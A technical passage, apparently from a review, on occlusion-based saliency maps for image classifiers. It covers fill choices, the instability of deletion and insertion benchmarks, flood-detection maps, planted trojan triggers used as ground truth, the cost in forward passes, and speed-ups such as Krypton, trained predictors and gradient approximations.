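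Their broader conclusion still holds after the correction. With a black fill, covering $a$ first gives scores of 0.5 and then 0, while covering $b$ first gives 0.6 and then 0, so $a$ should now come first. The best order therefore depends on the fill, even in a model with two inputs. If the noise averaged zero, the expected score would never change and every order would tie.

### Rankings that change with the fill

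The same thing happens in real networks. Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and then repeated it with other fills. Across their experiments they used eleven:

- five single colours: zero, a random colour, the image's mean, and the mean and median of the dataset
- two kinds of noise
- two ways of shuffling pixels, locally or across the whole image
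- two ways of scrambling the image's spatial frequencies

The ranking of the methods changed a lot from one fill to another. Deletion was just as unreliable for a vision transformer, in a test with nine fills and 6,000 explanations.

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared the gradient with two other methods on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output backwards through its layers, and Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values from samples. Lower scores are better.

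| Method | Score with noise | Score with blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

Switching to the blur fill moves LRP from last place to first. Both fills are common in the literature, so a researcher who preferred LRP could report the blur result without breaking any convention. The researcher must also choose how many pixels to cover per step, how to reduce the curve of scores to one number, and how to rescale the maps. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe how someone could search these settings for the combination that most favours one method.

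One proposal is to rank methods over many settings instead of one. That would make cherry-picking harder, but the ranking would still depend on which settings are included. If most of them share a flaw, the combined ranking will probably have it too.

Insertion looked better on the ResNet-50, where its rankings stayed fairly stable across the eleven fills in a test with 14,000 explanations. On the vision transformer, it depended more on the fill. Picard and colleagues still don't trust insertion, because the test begins with a completely covered image. They measured how unusual each partly covered image was for the model by the distance between the model's internal features for that image and for the nearest training image. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from more ordinary ones. They argue that insertion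 therefore favours maps that bring the model back to familiar images in as few steps as possible. If so, the ResNet-50 rankings agree across fills because they share a bias, and their agreement is weak evidence that the maps are faithful.

### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues suggest that a fill should remove the information it covers and keep the image close to the training data. They measure removal by how far the model's logits fall as the fill spreads. None of the existing fills they tested met both requirements. The fills that removed more information also produced images less like the training data.

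The ResNet confidently assigned classes to most of the pure-fill images tested, even though an image that consists only of fill should contain no evidence favoring any class.

Filling the masked area with generated content avoids strange images, but it may restore what the mask removed, such as the snow by which a classifier recognises a husky. In another of Picard and colleagues' examples, one method's map selected pixels more or less at random and another method's map selected a structured region. A diffusion model filled both sets of gaps with similar content, so the two maps would get nearly the same deletion score.

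Their own proposal is a fill designed for each model. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a phase (its position). They fix the strengths $r$ at the dataset's average and adjust the phases $\varphi$ until the features just before the final layer are as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^* = \underset{\varphi}{\arg\min}\; \big\lVert f_\ell\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi})\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

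where $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image and $f_\ell$ is the network up to its last layer. With all features at zero, the logits depend only on the last layer's fixed offsets, so the image gives the model nothing to go on. The resulting images look very different from one model to the next.

This fill achieved a better balance than the others, though both measures partly favour it by design. Zero features nearly guarantee low logits and, as Picard and colleagues point out, also limit the distance to the nearest training image. These properties apply to the fill as a complete image, but a 45-pixel piece of it pasted over a dog's face may not be neutral, since the network responds to the piece and its surroundings together.

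The optimiser may not find the best fill image, and it needs access to the network's internals. Two models would also need different fills, so their maps would no longer measure the same thing. And a better balance between the two requirements doesn't show that the resulting rankings of maps are correct.

### A symmetric test and a reliability score

Bluecher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) tried to reduce the test's dependence on the fill by combining deletion and insertion. According to Picard and colleagues, they found that the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the fill, and proposed a measure called symmetric relevance gain:

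$$\text{SRG} = \text{Insertion} - \text{Deletion}$$

Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score can cancel some errors. Suppose a map ranks scattered pixels first, and scattered covers lower the model's score whatever they hide. The deletion score might fall from 0.11 to 0.06, which makes the map look better, but the insertion score might also fall from 0.70 to 0.65, which makes it look worse. The difference is 0.59 in both cases. The errors cancel only if the pattern has the same effect in both tests.

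Bluecher and colleagues found that the combined measure gave fairly stable rankings. Picard and colleagues then tried it with 12 methods and 10 fills, and the rankings again depended on the fill. They think the earlier rankings looked stable because that study included no fills that remove a lot of information. That explanation fits their data, but it also suggests the measure may be useful when all the fills being compared remove little information.

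Bluecher and colleagues also proposed a way to score the fills themselves. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (Schlegel and Hänsch, 2026) describes this score, R-OMS, as the model's confidence in the correct class on covered images. A plausible fill should preserve this confidence, while one that causes artefacts should lower it. But a fill can also preserve confidence by hiding nothing. Leaving the patch unchanged would score very well, as would a generator that repainted the object perfectly. R-OMS is therefore better at detecting artefacts than at choosing a fill.

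Pihlgren and Främling (2025) used the symmetric measure to find out which settings of methods like RISE matter most. According to Schlegel and Hänsch, the study varied the segmentation (grid or superpixels), the sampling and number of masks, and the attribution method. The fill was a constant colour that faded towards the edges of each segment. Schlegel and Hänsch say that segmentation and sampling could affect the results more than the attribution method did, while Pihlgren and Främling's title names segmentation and smoothing. Either version fits Sakowicz's finding that the strength of the blur seemed to matter more than the shape of the cells. But the result depends on the symmetric measure, whose rankings Picard and colleagues found unstable.

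### Fixing the settings in advance

If everyone used the same settings, nobody could choose favourable ones. The benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) fixed the images, preprocessing and test settings for 13 methods, including occlusion, on eight models and 1,000 photographs.

One of their measures, faithfulness correlation, changes small random sets of pixels and checks whether sets with a higher total on the map change the score more. Perfect agreement would give 1. The averages for all methods and models were between −0.072 and 0.085. Occlusion averaged −0.007 on the ResNet-50, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods ($p = 0.57$).

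The test's design probably explains this result more than the maps do. Each set contained only 224 values, less than half a percent of the image, so changing them may barely move the score. The test also used only 20 sets per image instead of the software's default of 100. Finally, it used the absolute value of every map, so a patch that lowered the score counted as if it had raised it.

Their second faithfulness measure separated the methods somewhat better, but its results varied by model. Occlusion scored 0.160 on the ResNet-50 and −0.045 on Swin-B, a transformer that applies attention within small windows. Even in the pointing game, which needs no fill, the rankings of methods had an average correlation of only 0.35 between pairs of models. A standard protocol makes comparisons fairer, but someone still has to choose it, and a method that does well on one network may do poorly on another.

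### Contradictory maps of the same floods

Schlegel and Hänsch compared mask fills, sizes and shapes on the task of finding floods in satellite radar images. Their model, a U-Net, labels every pixel as water or background. The dataset contains about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven flood events. Water usually looks dark on radar, but so do mountain shadows.

Since the model outputs a probability for every pixel, they had to decide which output to track. They took the area $A$ that the model had originally labelled as water and averaged the fall in water probability over the part of it outside the patch:

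$$\phi_p = \frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{h \in A \setminus p}\big[f_h(x) - f_h(x_{p \to \text{fill}})\big]$$

where $f_h$ is the water probability at pixel $h$ and $N_p$ is the number of pixels in the sum. A positive value means that the patch helped the model find water elsewhere, and a negative value means that it got in the way.

They first compared overlapping and non-overlapping squares of 8, 32 and 128 pixels with superpixels of similar sizes, filling every patch with the mean value of background pixels. Larger patches gave larger values, as expected, since a 128-pixel square covers 256 times the area of an 8-pixel one. A narrow branch of a river got different values under a large square and under a superpixel that followed its course. Schlegel and Hänsch judged by eye that small squares and superpixels gave the most informative maps. These maps are easier to read but not necessarily more faithful.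 The deletion test compared only fills, with 32-pixel squares throughout, so the study can't show which size or shape is right.

They then kept 32-pixel squares and changed the fill.

| Fill | Typical map |
|---|---|
| Darkest value in the channel | positive almost everywhere, highest on land |
| Mean of the background pixels | water positive in some scenes, negative in others |
| One random value based on the surroundings | like the mean fill, with more local variation |
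| Patch from another image | like the mean fill, with more contrast between water and land |
| Shuffled pixels | highest along shorelines and narrow rivers |

The middle three fills give similar maps because most of the dataset is land, so a random value or patch usually looks like land.

To compare scenes, Schlegel and Hänsch sorted the images into five groups. In the group made up mainly of wide rivers and other large stretches of water, the mean fill gave water positive values and land negative ones. Shuffling reversed both signs. A reader would conclude from the mean-fill maps that water supports the prediction and from the shuffling maps that it interferes, although the model and the images are the same. Schlegel and Hänsch formed the groups partly from the values on the mean-fill maps, so the consistency of that fill within a group is less impressive than it looks, but this doesn't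 explain away the disagreement between the fills.

The darkest-value fill can add something new to the image. It resembles water, so covering a field puts a small, very dark "pond" in the middle of it. The probability of water then falls elsewhere in the image, and the field gets a high value. Schlegel and Hänsch think the strong contrast with the surrounding land confuses the model. The map shows the effect of adding the dark spot, which a user could easily mistake for the importance of the field.

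Shuffling changes little in the middle of a lake, but at a shoreline it mixes water with land and removes the boundary. The maps therefore show that the model depends on continuous boundaries. A constant fill would not have isolated this dependence. The finding is useful, but it is narrower than a full account of what the model used.

### A deletion test for floods

For the deletion test, Schlegel and Hänsch first used noise as the fill, but the model labelled the noisy regions as water whatever they had been before. So they instead replaced water with the image's mean land value and land with its mean water value. They compared the predicted water with the hand-labelled water using the Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match. After they removed very cloudy images, 44 remained, or about nine per group.

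Maps made with the darkest-value fill did poorly because they ranked land first. Their Dice score stayed near 0.8 at first and usually averaged over 0.7 across the test. The mean-fill maps did well in the two groups where they ranked water first. The score fell to about 0.3 within the first 30% of removals in one group and to a similar level within the first 10% in the other. In the groups where they ranked land first, the score averaged 0.6 to 0.7. With shuffling, the average was about 0.3 in the three groups with narrow or scattered water and about 0.7 in the other two.

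Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that no single fill is the most faithful in general, but that maps ranking water first match the model better. The second conclusion is less secure. As written, their formula for the Dice score still counts the pixels that the test has replaced. Each water pixel replaced with land therefore lowers the score directly, so a map that ranks water first will do well almost regardless of how the model recognises water.

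A similar doubt applies to shuffling. A small pond is mostly shoreline, so a map that reacts to broken shorelines also highlights the pond. When the deletion test removes the pond, the Dice score drops sharply and the map looks faithful. The map may have highlighted the right place for the wrong reason, which the test cannot detect.

### Planting the answer in the model

Researchers can test a method without choosing a fill if they already know what the model is using. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, arranged this by planting trojans, hidden rules that tie a trigger in the image to a wrong label. For each trigger, they pasted a 64-pixel picture at a random position in one of every 3,000 training images and changed those images' labels. They also varied the colours, added noise and blurred the edges so that the network wouldn't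 just learn to look for a sharp border.

| Trigger | Works on | New label | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiley emoji | any image | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| Clownfish | any image | albatross | 93.3% |
| Green star | wallets | orangutan | 98.0% |
| Strawberry | red wolves | goose | 92.0% |

They then made maps of 100 images containing triggers, using 16 attribution methods from the Captum library on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They scored each map by its pixel-by-pixel correlation with a mask equal to 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they also scored an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the model.

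Occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including LIME and the plain gradient, beat it on average, but by modest margins. An edge detector is easy to beat, so the result shows the weakness of the other methods at least as much as the strength of occlusion. Still, it is good evidence that covering a region and measuring the effect can find a cue that many elaborate methods miss.

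The scoring avoids the circularity because it doesn't involve covering any pixels. The correct answer is known from how Casper and colleagues trained the model, and the high success rates confirm that the triggers work. Bright spots caused by missingness bias don't improve a map's score unless they happen to fall on the trigger.

Researchers could also use planted triggers to measure that bias, because the photograph without the sticker shows what belongs underneath. Suppose "bullfrog" has a probability of 0.96 with the smiley, 0.00 on the original photograph, and 0.03 with a grey square over the smiley. The occlusion value is 0.93 and the evidence lost is 0.96, so the grey square has a bias of −0.03. For natural cues, there is no original photograph without the cue, so the evidence lost is unknown. Casper and colleagues scored only the location of the trigger and didn't make this comparison.

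Their correlation can score a vague map above a perfect one, because the mask covers the whole sticker. If the model recognises the smiley by a central region 32 pixels wide, a perfect map would highlight only that region. On a 224-pixel image, that map's correlation with the full mask would be 0.48, compared with 0.60 for a vague map that highlighted a 100-pixel square around the sticker.

### From stickers to natural photographs

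A pasted sticker is close to an ideal target for occlusion because it is compact, about the size of a typical patch, and can override everything else in the picture. If a square hides it, no second cue remains to support the false label. Natural objects often have backup cues, like the bird with a red beak and a striped wing. Casper and colleagues themselves warn that occlusion works poorly on small features, large features and sets of features.

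They also planted less convenient triggers in the same network but left them out of this comparison. Some changed the texture of the entire image, for example to jellybeans or wood grain, so no single square could hide them. Others were ordinary objects that already appeared in the photographs, such as forks and sandwiches. These natural triggers worked in only 31% to 43% of cases, which suggests that the network weighed them against other evidence, as it presumably does with most real cues. Occlusion's result on stickers doesn't show how well it would work on either kind of trigger.

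The experiment also compared occlusion with other methods, but it did not compare different occlusion masks. The same design could do so by scanning the planted images with several patch sizes and fills and checking which setting finds the trigger most reliably. The best setting would suit triggers like the ones in the test, but a patch that works well for a 64-pixel emoji might be useless for a hairline fracture.

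A radiology team could plant triggers that match the size and contrast of the artefacts it worries about, such as a ruler or a hospital's stamp, and choose the patch and fill that best reveal them. It would have to plant them by training a copy of the model, which may differ from the original in ways that affect the choice. For example, Casper and colleagues' network lost 2.9 percentage points of accuracy on clean images when they planted all twelve of their trojans.

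## The number of forward passes and ways to reduce it

Comparing patch sizes and fills on planted triggers requires a complete scan for every setting, and each scan takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes. Bau lists this slowness as the second disadvantage of occlusion. How much it matters depends on the model and the number of images. With an ordinary classifier, scanning one photograph takes a few seconds, but mapping 50,000 can take days. Most faster methods replace some of the measurements with estimates.

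### Counting the passes

Suppose an image is $W$ pixels wide and high, the patch is $k$ pixels wide and the stride is $s$. The patch starts at the left edge and has $W-k$ pixels of room to move, so it can take $\lfloor (W-k)/s \rfloor$ whole steps. Adding the starting position gives the number of positions per row. The same count applies vertically, so the scan needs

$$N = \left(\left\lfloor \frac{W-k}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2$$

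forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image.

On a 224×224-pixel image, 16-pixel patches without overlap have 14 positions per side and need 196 passes. Patches of 35 pixels at a stride of 8 have 24 positions per side and need 576 passes. Fong and Vedaldi used 784 passes for the same patch size and stride, which is the number of positions if patches may extend past the edge of the image. A patch then starts every 8 pixels across the full width, giving 224/8 = 28 positions per side. At a stride of 1, the 35-pixel patch needs 190² = 36,100 passes.

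*Incremental and Approximate Inference for Faster Occlusion-based Deep CNN Explanations* (Nakandala, Kumar and Papakonstantinou, 2019) gives a slightly different formula, with $\lfloor (W-k+1)/s \rfloor$ positions per side. It agrees with the one above at a stride of 1 but usually gives one fewer position per side at longer strides. For the 16-pixel patches, it gives 169 passes instead of 196.

Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of passes. A larger image requires more computation because there are more patch positions and each pass takes longer. With the 35-pixel patch and a stride of 8, a 448-pixel image needs 2,704 passes, compared with 576 for a 224-pixel image. Each pass through a convolutional network also takes about four times as much computation, so the whole scan takes about 19 times as much.

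The count rises much faster if the user covers several patches at once, for example to find cues that can replace each other. With 196 patches, there are 196 × 195 / 2 = 19,110 pairs and about 1.2 million groups of three.

Testing a map also requires forward passes. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) tests maps of vision transformers by covering 196 patches one after another, once from most to least important and once in reverse. Each map therefore requires 392 covered images, twice as many as an occlusion scan with the same patches would need.

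Mapping more classes doesn't require more forward passes. Each pass scores every class, so a single scan of a photograph of a dog and a ball produces a separate map for each of "Pomeranian" and "tennis ball".

### Computation and waiting time

The passes in an occlusion scan don't depend on each other's results, so the user can run them in any order or all at once. A graphics processor normally processes the covered images in batches. Nakandala and colleagues report that batching alone made their scans less than twice as fast, because the processor still does the same arithmetic. Splitting the scan across ten processors cuts the wait to about a tenth, but it doesn't reduce the total computation, or the cost if the user rents the processors by the hour.

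Published speeds give a rough idea of how long an occlusion map takes. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) ran a network about as complex as a ResNet-50 on more than 100 images per second, using one standard graphics processor. Nakandala and colleagues cite Zintgraf and colleagues' work on sampled fills as taking 500,000 passes and an hour for one image, or about 140 passes per second. A 10-pixel patch at a stride of 1 has 215² positions on a 224-pixel image, and ten samples at each position make 462,250 passes, which is close to the 500,000 cited.

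At 100 passes per second, the scans above would take:

| Patch and stride (pixels) | Passes per image | One image | 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, stride 16 | 196 | 2 seconds | 27 hours |
| 35, stride 8 | 576 | 6 seconds | 3.3 days |
| 35, stride 8, with overhang | 784 | 8 seconds | 4.5 days |
| 16, stride 4 | 2,809 | 28 seconds | 16 days |
| 35, stride 1 | 36,100 | 6 minutes | 209 days |

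These speeds are from 2017, and newer processors are much faster. At 1,000 passes per second, the 39.2 million passes in the third row would take about 11 hours.

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier estimate that covering an image pixel by pixel can take several hours. A 224 by 224 pixel image needs 50,176 passes, so three hours would mean about five passes per second. That seems too slow for an ordinary classifier on a graphics processor, though it could be right for a large model or a slow computer. The paper also mentions the usual remedy of covering small patches instead of single pixels. Non-overlapping patches of 10 by 10 pixels reduce the count to 484.

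### When the cost matters

Gaya-Morey and colleagues argue that time is rarely critical, because people mostly use these methods while developing a model, not in real time. Nakandala and colleagues disagree. They describe users who wait for each map during an interactive diagnosis, and who benefit when the wait falls from six minutes to two on an ordinary processor, or from a minute to 20 seconds on a graphics processor. Both seem right about their own users, since a developer can wait longer for a map than a radiologist with a queue of patients can.

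A user with a specific question may not need a full scan. Someone who suspects that a classifier depends on a hospital's stamp can run the model twice, once with the stamp visible and once with it covered. Krypton, Nakandala and colleagues' tool, has an interactive mode for placing the patch at a few chosen positions.

Video and three-dimensional scans need more forward passes because the patch also moves along a third dimension. Covering a 224-pixel cube with 16-pixel blocks takes 14³ = 2,744 passes. Gaya-Morey and colleagues used 1,183 positions for videos of 16 frames at 112 by 112 pixels. Since 1,183 = 7 × 13 × 13, the block probably had 7 positions in time and 13 along each axis of the frame. They found that the model's total running time grew in proportion to the number of passes.

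With a vision-language model, the number of forward passes also depends on the score. If the score is the probability of one fixed answer, each patch position takes a single pass. If the user wants to see how the wording of the answer changes, the model has to generate a new answer for each position, which takes a pass for each word or part of a word.

Some companies charge for every image a user submits. At an invented price of $0.002 per image, a scan of 784 passes costs $1.57, and scanning 50,000 images costs $78,400. Faster hardware doesn't reduce this cost, since the vendor charges per pass.

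The number of passes can also limit research. Fong and Vedaldi ran their pointing-game comparison on only about half of the COCO validation images because they lacked computing power. At 784 passes for each of the 20,721 images they kept, one kind of cover needed about 16 million passes, and they compared three kinds. Checking a finding with five fills and three patch sizes would take about 15 times as many passes.

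### Scanning coarsely first

The simplest way to reduce the number of forward passes is to use a longer stride. Moving the 35-pixel patch by 16 pixels instead of 8 reduces the number from 576 to 144, but the map then has a quarter as many measurements. A longer stride can be used even on a closed product.

Krypton has a two-stage version, called adaptive drill-down. It first scans the whole image at a long stride $S_1$, picks the fraction $r$ of the image where the score fell most, and scans only that part again at the short stride $S_2$. The number of passes falls by a factor of

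$$\frac{S_1^2}{S_2^2 + r\,S_1^2}$$

With strides of 16 and 4 pixels and a quarter of the image selected, the number of forward passes falls by a factor of 256/(16 + 64) = 3.2. If $r$ is the fraction of the image selected, the saving can never exceed a factor of $1/r$, which is four here, because the second stage scans that fraction at the finer stride.

The first stage can miss a small cue. Suppose a model recognises a bird by its eye, which is 12 pixels wide, and can still do so when half of the eye is hidden. If the eye is centred on the boundary between two 16-pixel patches, each patch hides only half of it and the score barely changes. The second stage then skips the area. A full scan at a stride of 4 would have hidden the whole eye at some position and found a large drop in the score. Nakandala and colleagues warn about this problem for regions smaller than the patch.

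A first stride longer than the patch is riskier still, because it leaves gaps. With a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 32, the first stage leaves three quarters of the image uncovered. Krypton chooses the first stride from a target speed-up, and the settings in its main tests imply strides of about 13 or 14 pixels for a 16-pixel patch, so there were no gaps.

The user also has to guess how much of the image matters. Nakandala and colleagues set $r$ to 0.1 for retinal scans, where they expected small regions of interest, and to 0.4 for chest X-rays. These settings are reasonable if the model relies on signs of the disease, but people often make occlusion maps to find out whether it does. If the model relies on a diffuse cue instead, such as the overall brightness of the scan, the important areas could extend well beyond the selected tenth, and the map would show those outside it only at the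 coarse resolution.

### Recomputing only what the patch changes

The covered images in a scan are nearly identical. A 16×16 patch changes only 0.5% of the pixels in a 224×224 image, yet an ordinary scan reruns the whole model for every patch position. Krypton runs the model once on the original image and stores the output of every layer. For each patch position, it then recomputes only the values that the patch could have affected and reuses the stored values for the rest.

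This works because each filter in a convolutional network looks at a small neighbourhood. If a region $w$ pixels wide changes, and the next layer has filters $K$ wide that move $S$ pixels at a time, the changed region in that layer's output is at most

$$w' = \left\lceil \frac{w + K - 1}{S} \right\rceil$$

values wide. A filter 3 pixels wide that moves one pixel at a time therefore widens a 16-pixel change to 18. The same formula applies to pooling layers, which shrink the grid by combining neighbouring values.

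VGG-16, the older convolutional network that Sakowicz also tested, uses filters of 3 by 3 throughout and halves the grid after each of its five blocks of layers. For a 16-pixel patch in the middle of the image, the formula gives these figures for the last convolution in each block:

| Block | Width of the grid | Width of the changed region | Share of the grid to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 20 | 0.8% |
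| 2 | 112 | 15 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 56 | 14 | 6% |
| 4 | 28 | 14 | 25% |
| 5 | 14 | 14 | 100% |

The early blocks need almost no new computation. By the end of the fifth block, the small square has affected the entire grid, so Krypton has nothing left to reuse.

In its exact mode, Krypton produces the same map as an ordinary occlusion scan. Nakandala and colleagues compared it with batching alone, using a 16-pixel patch and a stride of 4. They also tested an approximate mode, which did best on retinal scans. The last two columns give those results. A value below 1 means Krypton was slower.

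| Network | Exact, ordinary processor | Exact, graphics processor | Approximate, ordinary processor | Approximate, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 5.4× | 3.9× | 34.5× | 16.0× |
| ResNet-18 | 2.1× | 1.6× | 14.8× | 6.2× |
| Inception-v3 | 1.5× | 0.7× | 8.0× | 4.5× |

The exact method helps VGG-16 most because VGG-16's small filters and short strides spread a change slowly. Inception-v3 has many parallel branches, which limit how efficiently a graphics processor can do partial updates, so the exact method was slower than rerunning the whole network. Copying small pieces of stored data also takes time, and Nakandala and colleagues' first version for graphics processors gave no speed-up until they wrote code to do the copying in parallel.

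The approximate mode combines the two-stage scan with a second shortcut, which stops the changed region from growing beyond a set share of the grid. Krypton keeps the old values outside that limit, even though the patch would have altered them slightly. The argument is that few paths lead from the patch to the outermost positions, so ignoring the changes there loses little unless the network has unusually large weights on those paths. For example, after three layers with filters three values wide, a single changed value can affect seven positions through 27 paths, but only two of those paths lead to the outermost positions.

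For retinal scans with VGG-16, the two-stage scan was meant to use a fifth as many passes, so most of the gain over the exact mode probably came from measuring fewer positions. Krypton sets the limit on growth to reach a target visual similarity of 0.9 between the approximate and exact maps, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity exceeded the target in 80% of cases. A high score means the two maps would look much the same to a person, but it doesn't guarantee that each patch's value is accurate.

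*Incremental and Approximate Computations for Accelerating Deep CNN Inference* (Nakandala, Nagrecha and colleagues, 2020) extended Krypton to any convolutional network and to video from fixed cameras, where successive frames also share most of their pixels.

The approach is much less promising for vision transformers. Covering one tile changes the token of every other tile in the first attention layer, so almost nothing can be reused after that. Dropping the covered token instead of filling the tile also saves little, because the model still has to process the other 195 tokens. Krypton also can't speed up a scan of a closed product, because it needs access to every layer.

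### Training a network to predict the map

Dabkowski and Gal avoid scanning altogether. They train a second network to look at an image and predict which region matters to the classifier, in a single pass. The predicted mask $m$ is 1 inside the important region and 0 outside. During training, the network learns to minimise

$$\lambda_1\, \text{TV}(m) + \lambda_2\, \overline{m} - \ln f\big(\Phi(x; 1-m)\big) + \lambda_3\, f\big(\Phi(x; m)\big)^{\lambda_4}$$

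Here $\text{TV}(m)$ penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, $\overline{m}$ is the average of the mask, $f$ is the probability of the class, and $\Phi(x; m)$ is the image with the region $m$ covered. The third term favours a region that is enough for the classifier on its own, and the fourth favours one whose removal lowers the probability. The objective is close to the one Fong and Vedaldi use to optimise a mask, but here the optimisation happens once, during training, instead of separately for every image.

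They filled the covered area with a blurred copy of the image half the time, and otherwise with a random colour and noise, so that the network couldn't adapt to one fill. In 30% of cases they also requested a class that wasn't in the picture and rewarded the network for an empty mask. Without this, it marked the most prominent object regardless of the class requested.

After training on 250,000 images, the network produced more than 100 maps per second. When Dabkowski and Gal used the maps to draw boxes around objects for the classifier GoogLeNet, the error rate was 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for the optimised masks.

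However, the new map is a prediction. After training, the second network doesn't use the classifier, so nobody measures how the score changes when parts of the new image are covered. If the vendor updates the classifier so that it relies on the background, the second network will keep producing the same maps.

The boxes may also be accurate because of what the predictor has learned about objects. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a classifier usually needs only a dog's head to recognise the dog, while the labelled box includes its legs and tail. Yet they praise their masks as sharp enough to outline whole objects. Their ImageNet predictor is built on a ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs, even when it explains a different classifier, so it could mark a whole dog because it recognises dogs. They acknowledge that the predictor might have its own biases, and they trained another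 from scratch on a set of tiny images to show that it doesn't need a pretrained network. Its maps were easy to interpret, but that doesn't show whether they were faithful to the classifier.

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained some predictors for one fixed classifier and others against a changing pool of classifiers. In otherwise similar versions, the box-drawing error was 35.7% with the fixed classifier and 33.4% with the pool. But they explain that a predictor trained on the pool finds regions that any classifier might use and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. The predictor less suited to explaining the model in question therefore scored better on the test.

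Phang and colleagues also found that their predictor can be trained with far less data than Dabkowski and Gal used. With ten examples per class, or 10,000 images for all of ImageNet, the box-drawing error rose by only 0.7 percentage points. Their predictor takes the classifier's internal values for the new image as input, so if the classifier changed, it would at least receive different information, whereas Dabkowski and Gal's would not.

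Whether training a predictor is worthwhile depends on the number of maps needed. One training round through 250,000 images, with two covered versions of each, takes 500,000 forward passes of the classifier. That is about the same number as 638 scans of 784 passes each, not counting the gradients or the predictor's computation. A predictor makes sense for hours of video or a large archive, but for a few dozen photographs, scanning takes much less computation.

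*Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a more recent method for vision transformers and other image models. The method trains its predictor directly on smooth versions of the deletion and insertion tests, so high scores on those tests are poor evidence of faithfulness.

A user can check a predicted map with few forward passes by covering the region it marks and running the classifier on the result. If the score falls, the region mattered, at least with that fill. The check can't show whether the predictor missed other regions that matter.

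### Estimating the drop from the gradient

The most common shortcut uses the gradient, which a single backward pass through the network provides for every pixel at once. For a small change to the input, the score changes approximately in proportion to the gradient. Applying this to a covered patch gives

$$\phi_p \approx \sum_{i \in p} (x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the original value of pixel $i$ and $r_i$ is its value in the fill. One forward and one backward pass are therefore enough to estimate the occlusion value of every patch, for any patch size and any fill. For the linear model $f = 2a + b$, the estimate is exact.

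*Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (2022) uses this formula to avoid running a video model on every covered clip. It argues that the approximation is justified because the covered region is typically small, which makes the change to the input small. But the approximation also requires the change at each pixel to be small, and replacing a dog's black nose with mid-grey changes those pixels a lot.

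The estimate can be far from the real occlusion value. Suppose a model has two classes, and the lead of "dog" over the other class is $8a - 4$ logits, where $a$ is 1 if the dog's face is fully visible and 0 if it is covered. With the face visible, the lead is 4 and the probability of "dog" is 0.98. With the face covered, the lead is −4 and the probability is 0.02, so the occlusion value is 0.96. The gradient of the probability at $a = 1$ is 0.14, because the probability is already close to 1 and a small change in the face's visibility would barely affect it. Covering the face changes $a$ by 1, so the estimated drop is also 0.14, about a seventh of the real one.

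Using the logit as the score would fix this example, because the relationship is then linear, but it wouldn't fix the same problem inside the network. If an internal detector's output stops increasing once a beak is half visible, its gradient is zero when the beak is fully visible, even though covering the beak would switch the detector off.

The gradient can also be too large. Suppose the score is $a + 0.01 \sin(2\pi a / 0.01)$, which is a straight line with a tiny ripple. At $a = 0.6$ the slope is about 7.3, so the estimated effect of reducing $a$ to zero is about 4.4, while the true effect is 0.6. The ripple never moves the score more than 0.01 from the line. Irregularities like this may explain some of the speckle in gradient maps.

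The approximation also removes the benefit of averaging over many fills. The formula treats the model as linear around the image, so the average equals the result for a single mean-coloured fill.

Many gradient maps leave out the difference $x_i - r_i$, so they don't estimate the effect of removing anything. The simplest version, as Nishankar and colleagues define it, shows the absolute value of the gradient, so it also doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score.

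### Following the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients handles large changes better, because it measures the gradient at many points between a reference image $r$ and the original:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)\, d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image fades in from the reference, which is usually all black or grey. In the example of the dog's face, adding up the changing slope between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 1$ gives 0.96, the correct drop. Bau explains that the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the reference's score.

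Integrated gradients still doesn't produce an occlusion map, because its path changes every pixel at once, whereas an occlusion scan changes one patch and leaves the rest alone. For the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), with zero as the reference, each input's gradient equals the other input, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path. Integrated gradients therefore gives each input 1/2, while occlusion gives each 1. For $f = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, where either input alone is enough, integrated gradients again gives each input 1/2, while occlusion gives each 0. In both cases 1/2 is also each input's Shapley value, so Shapley values don't distinguish the two models either.

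In practice, the user replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of steps. Nakandala and colleagues used 50 steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. If a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward one, this is equivalent to 150 forward passes, or about a fifth of a 784-pass scan. They thought occlusion located the relevant regions better and took a similar amount of time, but they judged this from only three images.

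### Scrambling the model's weights

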